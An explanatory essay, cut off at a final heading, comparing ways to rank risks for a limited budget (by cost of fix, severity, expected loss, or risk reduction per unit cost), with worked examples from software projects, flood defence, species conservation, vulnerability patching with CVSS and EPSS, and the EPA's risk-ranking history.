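# Should the cost of a fix decide which risks are addressed? Cost-first and impact-first ranking

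## What does it mean to rank risks by the cost of fixing them?

Risk prioritisation means deciding which possible harms to address first when there is not enough money, time or staff to address them all. Engineers do it when they choose which faults to remove before a launch, environmental agencies when they divide a budget among pollutants, and governments and developers when they decide how much to spend on making advanced AI safe. One simple rule is to start with the harms that are cheapest to address. It often conflicts with another simple rule, which is to start with the harms that would do the most damage. A third rule, from economics and decision analysis, ranks remedies by how much risk each removes per unit of money spent.

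### The basic terms

The severity, or impact, of a harmful event is the size of the loss if the event happens. Severity doesn't account for how likely the event is, so analysts multiply it by the event's probability to get the expected loss. For example, a 1% yearly chance of losing $500 million is an expected loss of $5 million a year. In *Software Risk Management*, the software engineer Boehm (1991) calls expected loss "risk exposure". He reports that the more successful project managers he had watched at the contractor TRW and elsewhere set their priorities by it, generally without using the term.

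A fix is any measure that lowers the probability or severity of a harmful event. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) calls such measures "mitigation" in its *Risk Lexicon* (2010). A fix's risk reduction is the amount by which it lowers expected loss, and the residual risk is the expected loss that remains. If an event has probability *p* and severity *L*, and a fix removes a share *f* of the risk, the risk reduction is *f* × *p* × *L* and the residual risk is (1 − *f*) × *p* × *L*.

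The cost of a fix includes staff hours and delay as well as money. For an AI developer, it may include a later release or a weaker product, which AI researchers call the safety tax. *Opportunity Cost and Missed Chances in Optimizing Cybersecurity* also counts the gain people give up from every alternative they did not choose.

### Four orderings

Cost-first ranking puts the cheapest fix first and requires only price quotations. Impact-first ranking puts the most severe event first and requires only an estimate of severity. Ranking by expected loss also requires an estimate of probability. Ranking by reduction per unit cost, which is the risk reduction divided by the cost of the fix, requires the most information: severity, probability, price and an estimate of how well the fix works.

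Impact-first ranking and ranking by expected loss put risks in order, while the other two put fixes in order. The Harvard risk analyst Hammitt, in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, argues that ranking risks is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for getting the most safety out of limited resources. He imagines three risks, A, B and C, with A the largest and C the smallest, and draws a curve for each showing how the risk falls as spending on it rises. The curve's height shows the size of the risk, and its slope shows how much the next dollar would reduce it. The curve for C falls most steeply, followed by A and then B, so a small extra sum should go to C, even though it is the smallest risk.

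Some official guidance starts with a risk's impact rather than its fix. In its cybersecurity guidance, the US standards institute NIST asks organisations to prioritise each risk by its potential impact on their objectives, and also to record the projected cost of the response.

A small example shows how much the rankings can differ. An organisation faces five risks, P to T, and has a budget of $10 million for the year. Losses and costs are in millions of dollars. Each risk has one fix, which lasts a year, and the organisation cannot buy part of a fix.

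| Risk | Loss | Yearly probability | Expected loss | Cost of fix | Share of risk removed | Risk reduction | Reduction per unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10,000 | 0.0025 | 25 | 10 | 30% | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| Q | 500 | 0.04 | 20 | 6 | 80% | 16 | 2.67 |
| R | 100 | 0.10 | 10 | 4 | 75% | 7.5 | 1.88 |
| S | 10 | 0.30 | 3 | 2 | 60% | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| T | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.50 |

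The five expected losses add up to 59. Going down each list until the money runs out gives these results:

| Ordering | Fixes bought | Money spent | Risk removed | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest fix first | T, S, R | 7 | 9.8 | 49.2 |
| Greatest severity first | P | 10 | 7.5 | 51.5 |
| Greatest expected loss first | P | 10 | 7.5 | 51.5 |
| Greatest reduction per unit cost first | Q, R | 10 | 23.5 | 35.5 |

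An organisation that buys the cheapest fixes first has 3 left over, which is too little for Q, and R accounts for most of the risk reduction it achieves. One that starts with the worst risk spends its whole budget on a fix that removes less than a third of P. Spending the same 10 on Q and R would have reduced risk three times as much. A similar gap appears in simulations in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012). Simple indices that leave out cost achieved as little as 60% of the best possible risk reduction, while ranking by risk reduction per unit cost achieved 98 to 100% at all but the smallest budgets.

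Severity and expected loss give the same order here, but they don't always. Boehm scores the risks of a satellite project from 0 to 10 for probability and for loss. A shortage of processor memory scores 7 for loss and 1 for probability, so its expected loss is 7. A poor user interface scores 5 for loss and 6 for probability, so its expected loss is 30. A manager who looked at severity alone would rank the memory shortage above the interface.

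Hammitt allows that ranking risks by size is a useful shortcut when the largest risks also fall fastest with spending, which tends to happen when reducing people's exposure costs about the same for each risk. Ranking by cost would work if every fix removed about the same amount of risk, because the cheapest fix would then also be the best value. It fails in the table because the risk reductions there range from 0.5 to 16.

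Hammitt raises another difficulty with ranking risks by size, which is that there is no set way to divide them. Air pollution may rank high as a single risk, but if someone splits it into ozone, particulates and carbon monoxide, some of these will stay high and others will drop. Similarly, if the organisation listed P as three risks, one for each of three equally likely causes, each would have an expected loss of 8.3 and rank below R, even though the underlying danger was the same. The fix for P would still cost 10 and remove 7.5.

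A single risk can also have several fixes, so there may be no single "cost of fixing it". In Boehm's satellite project, a fatal software error would lose $20 million and has a 40% chance of occurring, an expected loss of $8 million. Persuading the programmers to adopt better methods costs nothing extra and lowers the chance to 10%, which leaves an expected loss of $2 million. Hiring a contractor to check the software independently costs $500,000 and lowers the chance to 4%, which leaves an expected loss of $800,000. The contractor therefore removes $1.2 million more expected loss than the free fix for an extra $500,000, so choosing the free fix because it is cheapest would leave the project $700,000 worse off in expectation.

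### Which fix comes first, and whether to buy it at all

An organisation can use a ranking to decide where to begin but not where to stop, and people often confuse the two questions. DHS assigns a different technique to each. Cost-effectiveness analysis measures how much an alternative delivers per unit of cost, which is enough to set priorities within a fixed budget. Cost-benefit analysis compares an alternative's costs with its benefits. A health agency can rank its programmes by lives saved per million dollars without putting a price on a life, but it has to set that price, at least implicitly, to decide whether the last programme on the list is worth funding.

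The table gives losses and costs in the same unit, so a fix is worth buying if it removes more expected loss than it costs. Only the fixes for Q and R meet this test. P's fix removes 7.5 of expected loss for 10, S's removes 1.8 for 2, and T's removes 0.5 for 1. An organisation that cares only about expected loss should therefore spend only 10, even with a budget of 1,000. With a budget of 6, it would have to leave R alone after buying Q's fix, although R's fix is well worth its cost of 4. A risk can go unaddressed because the money was better spent on another, or because no available fix was worth buying. These cases call for different responses, since a larger budget would pay for R's fix but would not make P's worth buying.

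The DHS definition of acceptable risk reflects this, since it treats a risk as acceptable when the costs and benefits of the measures that would reduce it don't warrant action at that time. Whether a risk is acceptable therefore depends on the available fixes as much as on the risk itself. If someone found a way to reduce P by the same amount for 5 instead of 10, P would no longer be acceptable, even though it had not become more dangerous.

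For a fix that works by making an event less likely, there is a convenient way to put the test. The fix pays for itself if the fall in probability times the severity is at least the cost, so the smallest fall that will do is

break-even reduction = cost of the fix ÷ severity.

A $10 million fix for an event that would destroy $10 billion must cut the event's probability by at least 0.001 ($10 million ÷ $10 billion) to break even. That is 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 1% to 0.9%. A cut of this size removes a tenth of a 1% risk but all of a 0.1% risk. If the event had only a 0.05% chance of happening, even a perfect fix would not break even. P has the same break-even point, but its fix lowers the probability by only 0.00075, so it isn't worth the price even though it costs just a thousandth of the loss at stake.

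Break-even analysis is attractive because people don't have to settle on a probability. They only have to judge whether the true figure is above or below the break-even point. In an example from DHS, a security policy would have had to make an attack a hundred times less likely for its benefits to match its costs. The decision-makers thought such a large reduction improbable and rejected the policy. DHS notes that analysts can instead calculate the lowest probability of attack at which a measure is worthwhile. If the $10 million fix halves the risk, it is worthwhile only if the event has at least a 0.2% chance of happening without it.

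How *much* to spend on a risk is a further matter, because most protection comes in degrees. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, model a firm that spends an amount *z* to protect a set of information. Without the spending, an attack would succeed with probability *v*; with it, the probability falls to *S*(*z*, *v*), quickly at first and then more slowly. Writing *L* for the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks, the net benefit is

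[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*.

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar removes exactly one dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of the function *S*, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best amount never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, though later authors constructed cases where it does. Gordon and Loeb also show that the best amount need not rise with vulnerability. Extremely vulnerable information may cost so much to protect that a firm does better to focus on moderately vulnerable information.

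*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), an account of the model for practitioners, gives an example in which the risk that should be funded first does not receive the most money. A company holds two databases, each worth $100 million. One has a 20% chance of a breach, and successive millions spent on it save $10 million, $3.3 million, $1.7 million and $1 million, so the company spends $4 million and stops. The other has an 80% chance of a breach. The first million spent there saves $70 million, the next two save $7 million and $1.7 million, and a fourth would save only $0.6 million, so the company stops at $3 million. The more exposed database has by far the stronger claim on the first million but receives less in total. The example assumes that protection works best where vulnerability is greatest, because the easy improvements are still there to make. The paper uses this assumption for illustration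 and does not test it.

### Why the dispute matters most for rare, severe risks

The choice of rule hardly matters for a frequent, minor harm such as T, and the facts are easy to gather. T happens about 25 times in fifty years, so the organisation can count the occurrences, install the fix, and see whether the count goes down.

P happens about once in 400 years, a yearly probability of 0.0025. At that rate, there is an 88% chance of fifty years passing without it. If the yearly probability is really 0.01, the chance is still 61%, so a clean fifty-year record does little to distinguish the two. The decision depends on which is right. The fix is not worth its price at 0.0025, but it is above 0.0033. At 0.01 it removes 30, more than Q and R together, so it should take the whole budget. The share of the risk that the fix removes is just as hard to check, because nobody can observe the catastrophes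 it prevents. At a yearly probability of 0.0025, the fix would break even if that share were 40% instead of 30%.

Ranking by risk reduction per unit cost gives the best answer when people have good numbers, but the numbers for P are mostly judgement. Cost-first and impact-first ranking avoid this problem because they don't require those numbers. Whatever P's probability, cost-first ranking puts it last and impact-first ranking puts it first, so using either method amounts to making an unstated guess about the figures it leaves out.

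In ordinary projects, people can often pay to reduce the uncertainty. Boehm's satellite team could not tell whether its software's fault-protection features would slow it down too much. They put the probability between 4 and 8 on the ten-point scale. Multiplied by a loss of 7, that gave a score between 28 and 56, so the risk could be anywhere from middling to the most urgent on the list. Boehm's answer was a ten-week prototype for $70,000, but such a trial is seldom possible for rare catastrophes.

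Expected loss may also be the wrong thing to count when a loss would be catastrophic. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model because people who face a loss that large would rather give up its expected value for certain than run the risk. Their willingness to pay, the most they would give up to be rid of the risk, is therefore higher than the expected loss. If P would ruin a society, that society might reasonably pay 10 for a fix that removes 7.5 of expected loss.

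## Which ranking removes the most risk from a fixed budget?

Spending a fixed budget on fixes is an example of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs a bag that can carry only so much weight and wants the contents to be worth as much as possible. The fixes are the items, their costs are the weights and their risk reductions are the values. Suppose there are *n* fixes, and fix *j* costs *c*ⱼ and brings a risk reduction of *r*ⱼ. The organisation chooses how much of each fix to buy, *x*ⱼ, so as to make

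*r*₁*x*₁ + *r*₂*x*₂ + … + *r*ₙ*x*ₙ

as large as possible, while the total cost, *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*x*ₙ, stays within the budget. If half the money for a fix buys half its risk reduction, *x*ⱼ can take any value from 0 to 1. If the fix comes whole or not at all, *x*ⱼ must be either 0 or 1.

### Divisible fixes

When the organisation can buy fixes in parts, ranking them by risk reduction per unit cost removes the most risk from a fixed budget. George Dantzig established this in 1957, and Martello and Toth give a short proof in their textbook chapter *0-1 Knapsack problem*. The proof shows that moving money from a fix with a lower ratio to an unfinished fix with a higher ratio always improves the plan. In the earlier table, for example, S's fix removes 0.90 of risk per unit of cost and Q's removes 2.67. If Q's fix is not yet fully funded, moving $1 million to it from S's gives up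 $0.90 million of risk reduction and gains $2.67 million, a net gain of $1.77 million. The best plan therefore pays for each fix in full, starting with the highest ratio, and spends whatever is left on part of the next one.

The proof assumes that each fix works the same whatever else the organisation buys, which is false of fixes that work only together. It also assumes that the last dollar spent on a fix achieves as much as the first. *Resource Allocation* (Bland, Li and colleagues, 2024), a chapter on protecting countries from pests and diseases, gives a counterexample. An agency that inspects air freight containers for insects starts with those whose histories look most suspicious. Every inspection costs the same, but each further container is less likely to contain insects. The exchange argument still holds if the agency applies it one dollar at a time, comparing how much risk the next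 dollar would remove (the slope of Hammitt's curves) and spending it where that is greatest.

An average can therefore mislead. Bland and colleagues cite an estimate that Australia's biosecurity system costs A$10 billion over fifty years and prevents about A$325 billion of damage, a return of roughly 30 to 1. That is a good reason to have the system, but the agency can't work out from it what another million dollars would achieve or which pest to spend it on.

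### Indivisible fixes

Many fixes can't be bought in part, and ranking them by ratio can then miss the best plan. Suppose P's fix removed all of P's risk instead of 30%. It would remove 25 for a cost of 10, a ratio of 2.5, just behind Q's. An organisation that followed the ranking with a budget of 10 would buy Q's fix for 6, leaving too little for P's, and then buy R's for 4. Together these would remove 23.5, while P's fix alone would have removed 25.

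If fixes were divisible, the organisation could spend the 4 left over after Q on four-tenths of P's fix and reduce risk by 16 + 10 = 26. No plan made of whole fixes can reduce it by more, so the ratio order is at most 2.5 short of the best such plan.

The shortfall can be much larger. Suppose an organisation has a budget of 100 and can choose between a fix that costs 1 and removes 2 units of risk and one that costs 100 and removes 150. The small fix has the higher ratio, so the organisation buys it first and can no longer afford the large one. It removes 2 units when it could have removed 150. *0-1 Knapsack problem* gives a simple safeguard: compare the ratio order's result with the single fix that removes the most risk, and take whichever removes more. This always achieves at least half of the best possible reduction. The best plan can't remove more risk than the fixes bought before the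 first one that doesn't fit, plus that one, so one of those two parts must remove at least half as much as the best plan. With the improved fix for P, the safeguard finds the best plan.

An organisation with a computer doesn't need to settle for half. A method called dynamic programming considers the fixes one at a time and finds the best result for every budget up to the real one. Writing *V*ⱼ(*b*) for the most risk that the first *j* fixes can remove with a budget of *b*,

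*V*ⱼ(*b*) = the larger of *V*ⱼ₋₁(*b*) and *V*ⱼ₋₁(*b* − *c*ⱼ) + *r*ⱼ.

The first term is for leaving fix *j* out, and the second is for buying it and spending the rest of the money as well as possible on the earlier fixes. If fix *j* costs more than *b*, only the first term applies. Five fixes and a budget of 10 require about fifty such comparisons. In practice, the hard part is estimating the costs and risk reductions.

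### How much a ranking loses by leaving out cost

Cox measured the loss by simulation. The indices he tested are common in commercial risk software and include probability times impact, and threat times vulnerability times consequence. He drew each component independently, with every value in its range equally likely, and assumed that no fix affected another. He chose these conditions because they favour simple indices. Even so, ranking by these indices removed as much as 40% less risk than the best possible choice of fixes.

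Ranking fixes by risk reduction per unit cost came close to the best result except at the smallest budgets. The knapsack argument may explain this pattern. The ranking falls short of the best possible result by at most the risk reduction from the first fix that doesn't fit the budget. When the budget covers fifty fixes, one more would add only a small share to the total, but when it covers one or two, the fix that doesn't fit may remove more risk than everything the organisation has bought.

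*Ranking environmental projects 2*, a post on the economics blog Pannell Discussions, found a smaller loss in a simulation of 1,000 funding rounds, each with 100 environmental projects and enough money for a tenth of them. Ranking by benefit alone lost 19% of the achievable benefit. Ranking by benefit minus cost still lost 12%, because subtracting the cost ignores what else the money could buy. For example, a project with a benefit of 7 and a cost of 2 ranks above one with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, because its net benefit is 5 rather than 4. But two projects like the second would deliver a benefit of 10 for the same total cost of 2.

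The two simulations used invented projects, so neither 19% nor 40% is a forecast for a real agency. How much an agency loses by leaving cost out of its ranking depends on how widely its costs vary, and it would lose nothing if every fix cost the same.

### Which costs and which starting point

Dividing by cost requires a decision about which costs to count. Pannell Discussions gives the example of a project with benefits of $10 million that needs $2 million from a funding programme and $1 million from private firms. The ratio is 3.3 if the benefits are divided by both costs (10 ÷ 3), or 4.5 if the firms' money is subtracted from the benefits instead ((10 − 1) ÷ 2). The second ratio is correct for the programme's managers because only the programme's own money is in fixed supply. If two budgets are limited, such as one for building and another for maintenance, no single ratio gives the right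 order.

The benefit-cost ratio also depends on the starting point used for comparison. Špačková and Straub (2015), in *Cost-benefit analysis for optimization of risk protection under budget constraints*, found three definitions of the ratio in use for flood protection. Some analysts compare an option with the present level of protection. Others compare it with doing nothing, which includes letting the existing defences decay. Still others measure the fall in risk from the present level but count the option's full cost, without subtracting what it would have cost to maintain the present defences.

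Špačková and Straub tested whether the definition of the ratio matters with an example in which six flood regions share one budget. The figures are hypothetical but based on real cases. In the first region, one option has a ratio of 1.6 when compared with the present level, 2.0 when compared with doing nothing, and 0.7 under the mixed definition. An agency that requires a ratio of at least 1 would therefore approve these flood defences under the first two definitions and reject them under the third.

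With a budget of €35 million, all three definitions did badly. Each left a residual risk of about €68 million across the six regions, while the best plan left €31.9 million and cost only about €1 million more. Most of the difference came from the third region, which had these options (in millions of euros):

| Option in region 3 | Cost | Residual risk | Risk removed per euro, compared with doing nothing |
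|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 92.4 | – |
| X | 8 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| Present defences | 10 | 44.0 | 4.8 |
| Y | 19 | 0.7 | 4.8 |
| Z | 23 | 0.45 | 4.0 |

X has the highest ratio, so an agency that compares options with doing nothing picks X and stops. But going from X to Y would cost another 11 and remove a further 49.3, or 4.5 per euro. The agency instead spends 10 in the sixth region, where it removes 12.9, or 1.3 per euro. Ranking by ratio works when an agency can fund any combination of projects, but X and Y are alternatives, so the agency has to compare the extra risk Y removes with its extra cost.

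Špačková and Straub show that the best plan demands the same return on the last euro in every region. They write the problem as minimising total cost plus total risk within the budget, and the solution satisfies

d*R*ᵢ ÷ d*C*ᵢ = −α

in each region *i*, where *R*ᵢ is the region's risk, *C*ᵢ is its spending and α is the same number everywhere. When the options are separate schemes, each region picks the one with the smallest α*C* + *R*. At €35 million, α is about 1.9, so Y passes easily in the third region and nothing passes in the sixth. A central agency can thus announce one number and leave the engineering to the regions, provided it knows enough about them to choose the number well.

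The rule still ranks by ratio, so it can miss the best plan when schemes are indivisible. With €18 million, it selects a plan that spends €8 million and leaves a risk of €114 million, while checking every combination gives a plan that spends all €18 million and leaves €91.9 million. Špačková and Straub think that holding back the rest of the money may still be sensible, because another €1 million would pay for Y and reduce the total risk to about €65 million. This helps only if the agency expects more money soon.

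### Threatened species in New Zealand

New Zealand has about 2,000 threatened species, and in 2006 its conservation department had NZ$32 million a year to improve their status. In 2009, conservation biologists compared ways of choosing among 32 of the country's species projects. Their preferred method combined a project's benefit, chance of success and cost. The others ranked projects by cost alone, by the value of the species, or by how threatened the species was. Here, value corresponds to severity and threat status to probability.

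Ranking by value alone or threat alone paid for fewer species than the combined method did. The biologists ran two versions of the combined method, both of which took account of cost. When all species counted equally, the budget covered 16 of the 32 projects. When they gave more weight to species they valued more, for example because of a distinctive evolutionary history, it covered 11. The five-project difference comes from valuing some species more than others, not from a worse ranking rule. A formula can show the effect of that choice, but people still have to decide how much weight each species should get.

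The comparison used real projects and budgets, so it is more realistic than the simulations. But it used benefits estimated before the work began, not the number of species that recovered. The Australian state of New South Wales later used the same approach for 368 threatened species, with experts supplying the estimates.

### Choosing by one factor alone

Often nobody can calculate the ratio, and an organisation has to rank by whichever factor it knows. The best factor to use is the one that varies most from one fix to another. To see why, write *C* for the cost of a fix, so that

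reduction per unit cost = *f* × *p* × *L* ÷ *C*,

and take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition:

log ratio = log *f* + log *p* + log *L* − log *C*.

Suppose the four terms vary independently across the fixes, and let σ with the matching letter stand for each one's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The squares of the standard deviations add up, so the spread of the log ratio is

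σ(total) = √(σ*f*² + σ*p*² + σ*L*² + σ*C*²).

Because log *L* is independent of the other terms, its covariance with the log ratio is just σ*L*². A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which gives

correlation of severity with the ratio = σ*L*² ÷ (σ*L* × σ(total)) = σ*L* ÷ σ(total).

Likewise, each other factor's correlation with the log ratio is that factor's spread divided by the total spread. The correlation is negative for cost because a higher cost lowers the ratio.

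If the standard deviations, measured in powers of ten, are 2 for severity, 1 for probability, 1 for cost and 0.5 for the share removed, severities often differ by a factor of 100 or more and costs by a factor of ten. The ratio of risk removed to cost then has a standard deviation of √(4 + 1 + 1 + 0.25) = 2.5, so it has a correlation of 0.8 with severity and 0.4 with low cost. If the logarithms follow bell curves, impact-first ranking puts two randomly chosen fixes in the right order about 80% of the time, compared with 63% for cost-first ranking and 50% for a coin toss.

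Either dividing severity by cost or multiplying it by probability raises the correlation to √5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.89. An organisation with these spreads that knows the severity of its risks should next find out the cost of the fixes or the probability of the events, whichever is easier to learn.

These spreads are assumptions, and other spreads could reverse the result. If costs had a standard deviation of 2 and severities of 1, cheapness would correlate at 0.8 and severity at 0.4. Cost-first ranking is the better shortcut when the risks are similar in size and the fixes range from changing a setting to constructing a building.

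A more serious problem is that severe events tend to be rarer than mild ones. An organisation that ranks by severity therefore tends to put improbable risks first, which partly cancels the benefit of choosing severe ones. The size of this effect depends on how quickly probability falls as severity rises. The table keeps the other spreads the same, along with a spread of 1 in probability that is unrelated to severity.

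| When severity rises tenfold, probability typically | Correlation of severity with the ratio | Correlation of cheapness with the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| stays the same | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| falls to about a third | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| falls to a tenth | 0 | 0.67 |

In the bottom row, an event ten times as bad is ten times as rare, so the average expected loss is the same at every severity and knowing the severity does not help. If probability falls even faster, impact-first ranking does worse than chance. From risk T to risk P, the loss rises 5,000-fold and the probability falls 200-fold, which puts the five risks between the middle and bottom rows. P's fix also costs ten times as much as T's, which weakens the case for ranking by severity in the same way as a lower probability.

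### Severity against probability in software

Software security provides a large-scale test of ranking by severity. Organisations learn of far more flaws in their software than they can quickly patch, and many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to choose which to patch. It rates each flaw from 0 to 10, according to how much damage an attack could do and how easily an attacker could carry it out. The main alternative is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within the next thirty days.

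Ranking flaws by the chance of an attack alone should work better than ranking them by severity alone, because it varies more from flaw to flaw. Severity scores stop at 10 and bunch near the top, while the chance of an attack is close to zero for most flaws and high for a few.

Security researchers judge a ranking by its coverage, the share of exploited flaws that it tells people to patch, and its efficiency, the share of the flaws it tells people to patch that attackers do exploit. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, from the company that maintains the model, compares a common severity rule with an EPSS threshold set to give about the same coverage:

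| Rule | Share of all flaws to patch | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| Patch every flaw above the EPSS threshold | 6% | about the same | 47% |

For the same coverage, the severity rule requires more than eight times as many patches. The company has since replaced the model with a fifth version, released on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the fifth version scores 0.633 on a measure of ranking accuracy, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version, about 0.025 for a random guess and 1 for a perfect model.

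Empirical Security sells services built on EPSS, so an outside test is useful. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood thirty days after publication. They used each system to select 5% of the flaws, then counted how many of those were added to the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the next 180 days. They excluded flaws already on the list.

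Among 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025, 40 later joined the list. The top 5% by EPSS included 16 of them and the top 5% by CVSS included 5, while a random 5% would have included about 2. Among 15,141 flaws from the first three months of 2026, only 11 joined the list, of which CVSS caught 4 and EPSS 3. That difference of one flaw is too small to mean much, and it depends on how ties in the CVSS ranking are broken. Of the 758 places in the CVSS top 5%, 589 went to flaws with the same score of 9.8, and Martinuz and Ceravolo filled these places in order of publication. Other choices among the tied flaws would have caught between 1 and 5. For the 2025 flaws, no choice would have caught more than 9, so EPSS's advantage there holds however the ties are broken.

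EPSS does much worse in this test than in its maintainer's, and more than half of the flaws that joined the list were in neither system's top 5%. This test is harder, which probably explains much of the gap. Empirical Security scored the whole catalogue of published flaws, many of which attackers have used for years, while Martinuz and Ceravolo looked only at recent flaws with no official record of exploitation. Their example of a flaw published in December 2025 shows how much the model depends on early signs of trouble. EPSS gave it a 3.5% chance of exploitation after a week and 64% after a month, and it joined the list in March. Work by Parla, cited in *FORGE* (2026), also shows that severe flaws often have a low EPSS score, or none, when they join the list.

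Both tests count exploited flaws and weight them equally, although one flaw may expose a test server and another a hospital's records. The results therefore don't show that ranking by severity is worse in general. EPSS predicts exploitation but, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out, doesn't estimate its impact. A test that measured losses would be fairer to CVSS, but it would need data on the damage from each attack.

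The choice between the two systems has become more pressing because AI now finds flaws faster than organisations can patch them. The number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*). If the severity rule still selects about half of all flaws, it would now select about 50,000 a year, though any one organisation uses only some of the affected software. Attackers seem to exploit few of the new flaws. The security firm VulnCheck found that just 1% of those discovered by AI had been exploited (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Even so, Google found that exploitation has grown by almost 100% (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*).

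Expert advice now gives more weight to the probability that a flaw will be exploited. In April 2026, Anthropic, the AI developer whose Claude Mythos Preview model had begun finding flaws in large numbers, published a guide advising security teams to patch known exploited flaws first and then "use EPSS to prioritize the rest" (Roytman, *Predict, Don't Enumerate*). In November, Abdullahi argued that teams should combine exploitation data with how exposed a system is and how much the business depends on it (*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). This approach comes closer to ranking by expected loss.

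There is less evidence that practice has followed. VentureBeat's *Claude Mythos exposed a hard truth* says most patching programmes still rank by CVSS alone, but gives no figure. Some large organisations have responded by patching more. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July monthly release, and Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws Mythos had found.

Neither CVSS nor EPSS includes the cost of a patch, and counting patches treats them all as equally expensive. That has become harder to defend since November 2026, when outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that suggests rushed patching was a cause. A patch that might shut down a payment system costs far more than one for an office printer, so it needs to remove more risk to get the same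 priority.

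## Have regulators and courts let cost decide which risks are addressed?

In 1987, officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ranked the country's environmental problems by the harm each was doing, to see whether the agency was working on the right ones. Morgenstern (1987), who ran the EPA's policy analysis office, explains why they thought this necessary in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*. Morgenstern writes that an agency should ideally rank its possible projects and work down the list until the money runs out. Instead, the EPA had nine major statutes to carry out, with more goals than it could meet and no guidance on which to leave unmet. Most budget decisions slightly raised or lowered a programme's existing funding, and officials rarely compared one programme with another.

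The officials divided the field into 31 problems, such as abandoned waste sites and pesticide residues on food. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other illness, damage to nature, and losses such as corroded buildings and poor visibility, and didn't combine the rankings. They deliberately left out what each problem would cost to fix and whether anyone knew how to fix it, which kept the work manageable. Morgenstern adds that this made the project less threatening to participants, because a ranking without costs did not translate directly into recommended priorities.

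Their report, *Unfinished Business*, found that effort was poorly matched to risk. According to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the officials judged hazardous waste sites to be a relatively low risk, yet these sites received extensive attention and money. Indoor air pollution and pesticides posed greater risks and received far less. GAO traced part of the mismatch to the EPA's statutes, which have different standards and leave the agency little room to rank problems across programmes.

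A low rank did not always mean the EPA could safely do less. The officials measured only the risk that remained with existing controls in place, so a problem could rank low because an expensive programme was working. They acknowledged that the EPA's attention might be keeping some low risks low.

William Reilly, who took over the EPA in 1989, asked its Science Advisory Board to check the agency's ranking. The board's report, *Reducing Risk* (1990), supported the earlier finding, and Reilly told each office to justify its budget by the risk it intended to remove. In early 1991, four years after the agency had ranked risks by size, the White House budget office encouraged agencies to set priorities by the cost of each life saved.

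### Worst first, most per dollar, or neither

The research institute Resources for the Future brought supporters and critics of these ideas together in Annapolis in November 1992, and published their papers as *Worst Things First?* (1994). One argument for dealing with the worst problems first is that, without such a rule, agencies prioritize whatever people are worried about. In the opening chapter, Finkel recalls that attention moved from burning rivers in the late 1960s to waste sites in the late 1970s and then to the climate and the ozone layer. Ranking by size gives officials a reason to work on a large problem that has no lobby behind it. It also draws attention to large risks that nobody yet knows how to reduce, which would not appear on a list of available fixes.

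Others wanted the most risk reduction for each dollar. In Illinois Municipal Review (1990), Terry Davies, one of Reilly's senior officials, says that finding the biggest payoff means considering how feasible and costly the fixes are as well as how risky the problem is. In the standard example, from *Fortune* magazine, the country was spending at least $6 billion a year on hazardous waste sites, which caused perhaps 500 cancer deaths a year. It was spending about $100 million a year on indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas that caused as many as 20,000. Spending per potential victim was therefore $12 million for waste and $5,000 for radon.

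The example has the same weakness as the average return on Australia's biosecurity system, because neither the $12 million nor the $5,000 measures how many deaths another dollar would prevent. If there were no way to remove radon from a house, the calculation would still give $5,000. Radon was a good candidate for more money because householders could remove it, which an analyst has to establish separately.

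Some critics rejected both rankings. McCloskey, then chairman of the Sierra Club, had already set out much of their case in *Debating the Problems That Underlie Pollution Control Problems* (1988). McCloskey wrote that environmentalists opposed companies imposing a risk on people when a suitable alternative existed, and wanted regulators to act before they had proof of injury. On this view, regulators should ask whether a hazard is necessary before asking how large it is. Environmentalists also thought it wrong to risk other people's health without their consent, even if the majority benefited.

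Bullard (1994), in *Unequal Environmental Protection*, argued for bringing environmental justice into these decisions. Ranking by total harm can give low priority to a severe risk that falls on a few people. For example, a pollutant that gives ten million people a 1 in 100,000 chance of cancer causes 100 cases, while an incinerator that gives 1,000 neighbours a 1 in 100 chance causes 10. The pollutant ranks higher, although each neighbour of the incinerator faces a risk a thousand times greater. Finkel describes a "soft" form of ranking that tries to meet this objection by letting the public adjust the experts' order for fairness, dread and mistrust.

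Prevention and justice are good reasons for a ranking to count more factors, but agencies still need a ranking. By McCloskey's own count, the EPA had set standards for only 6 of 86 known toxic air pollutants in 18 years. An agency that wanted to prevent all 86 hazards would still have had to choose which to work on next.

### What the same money could have bought

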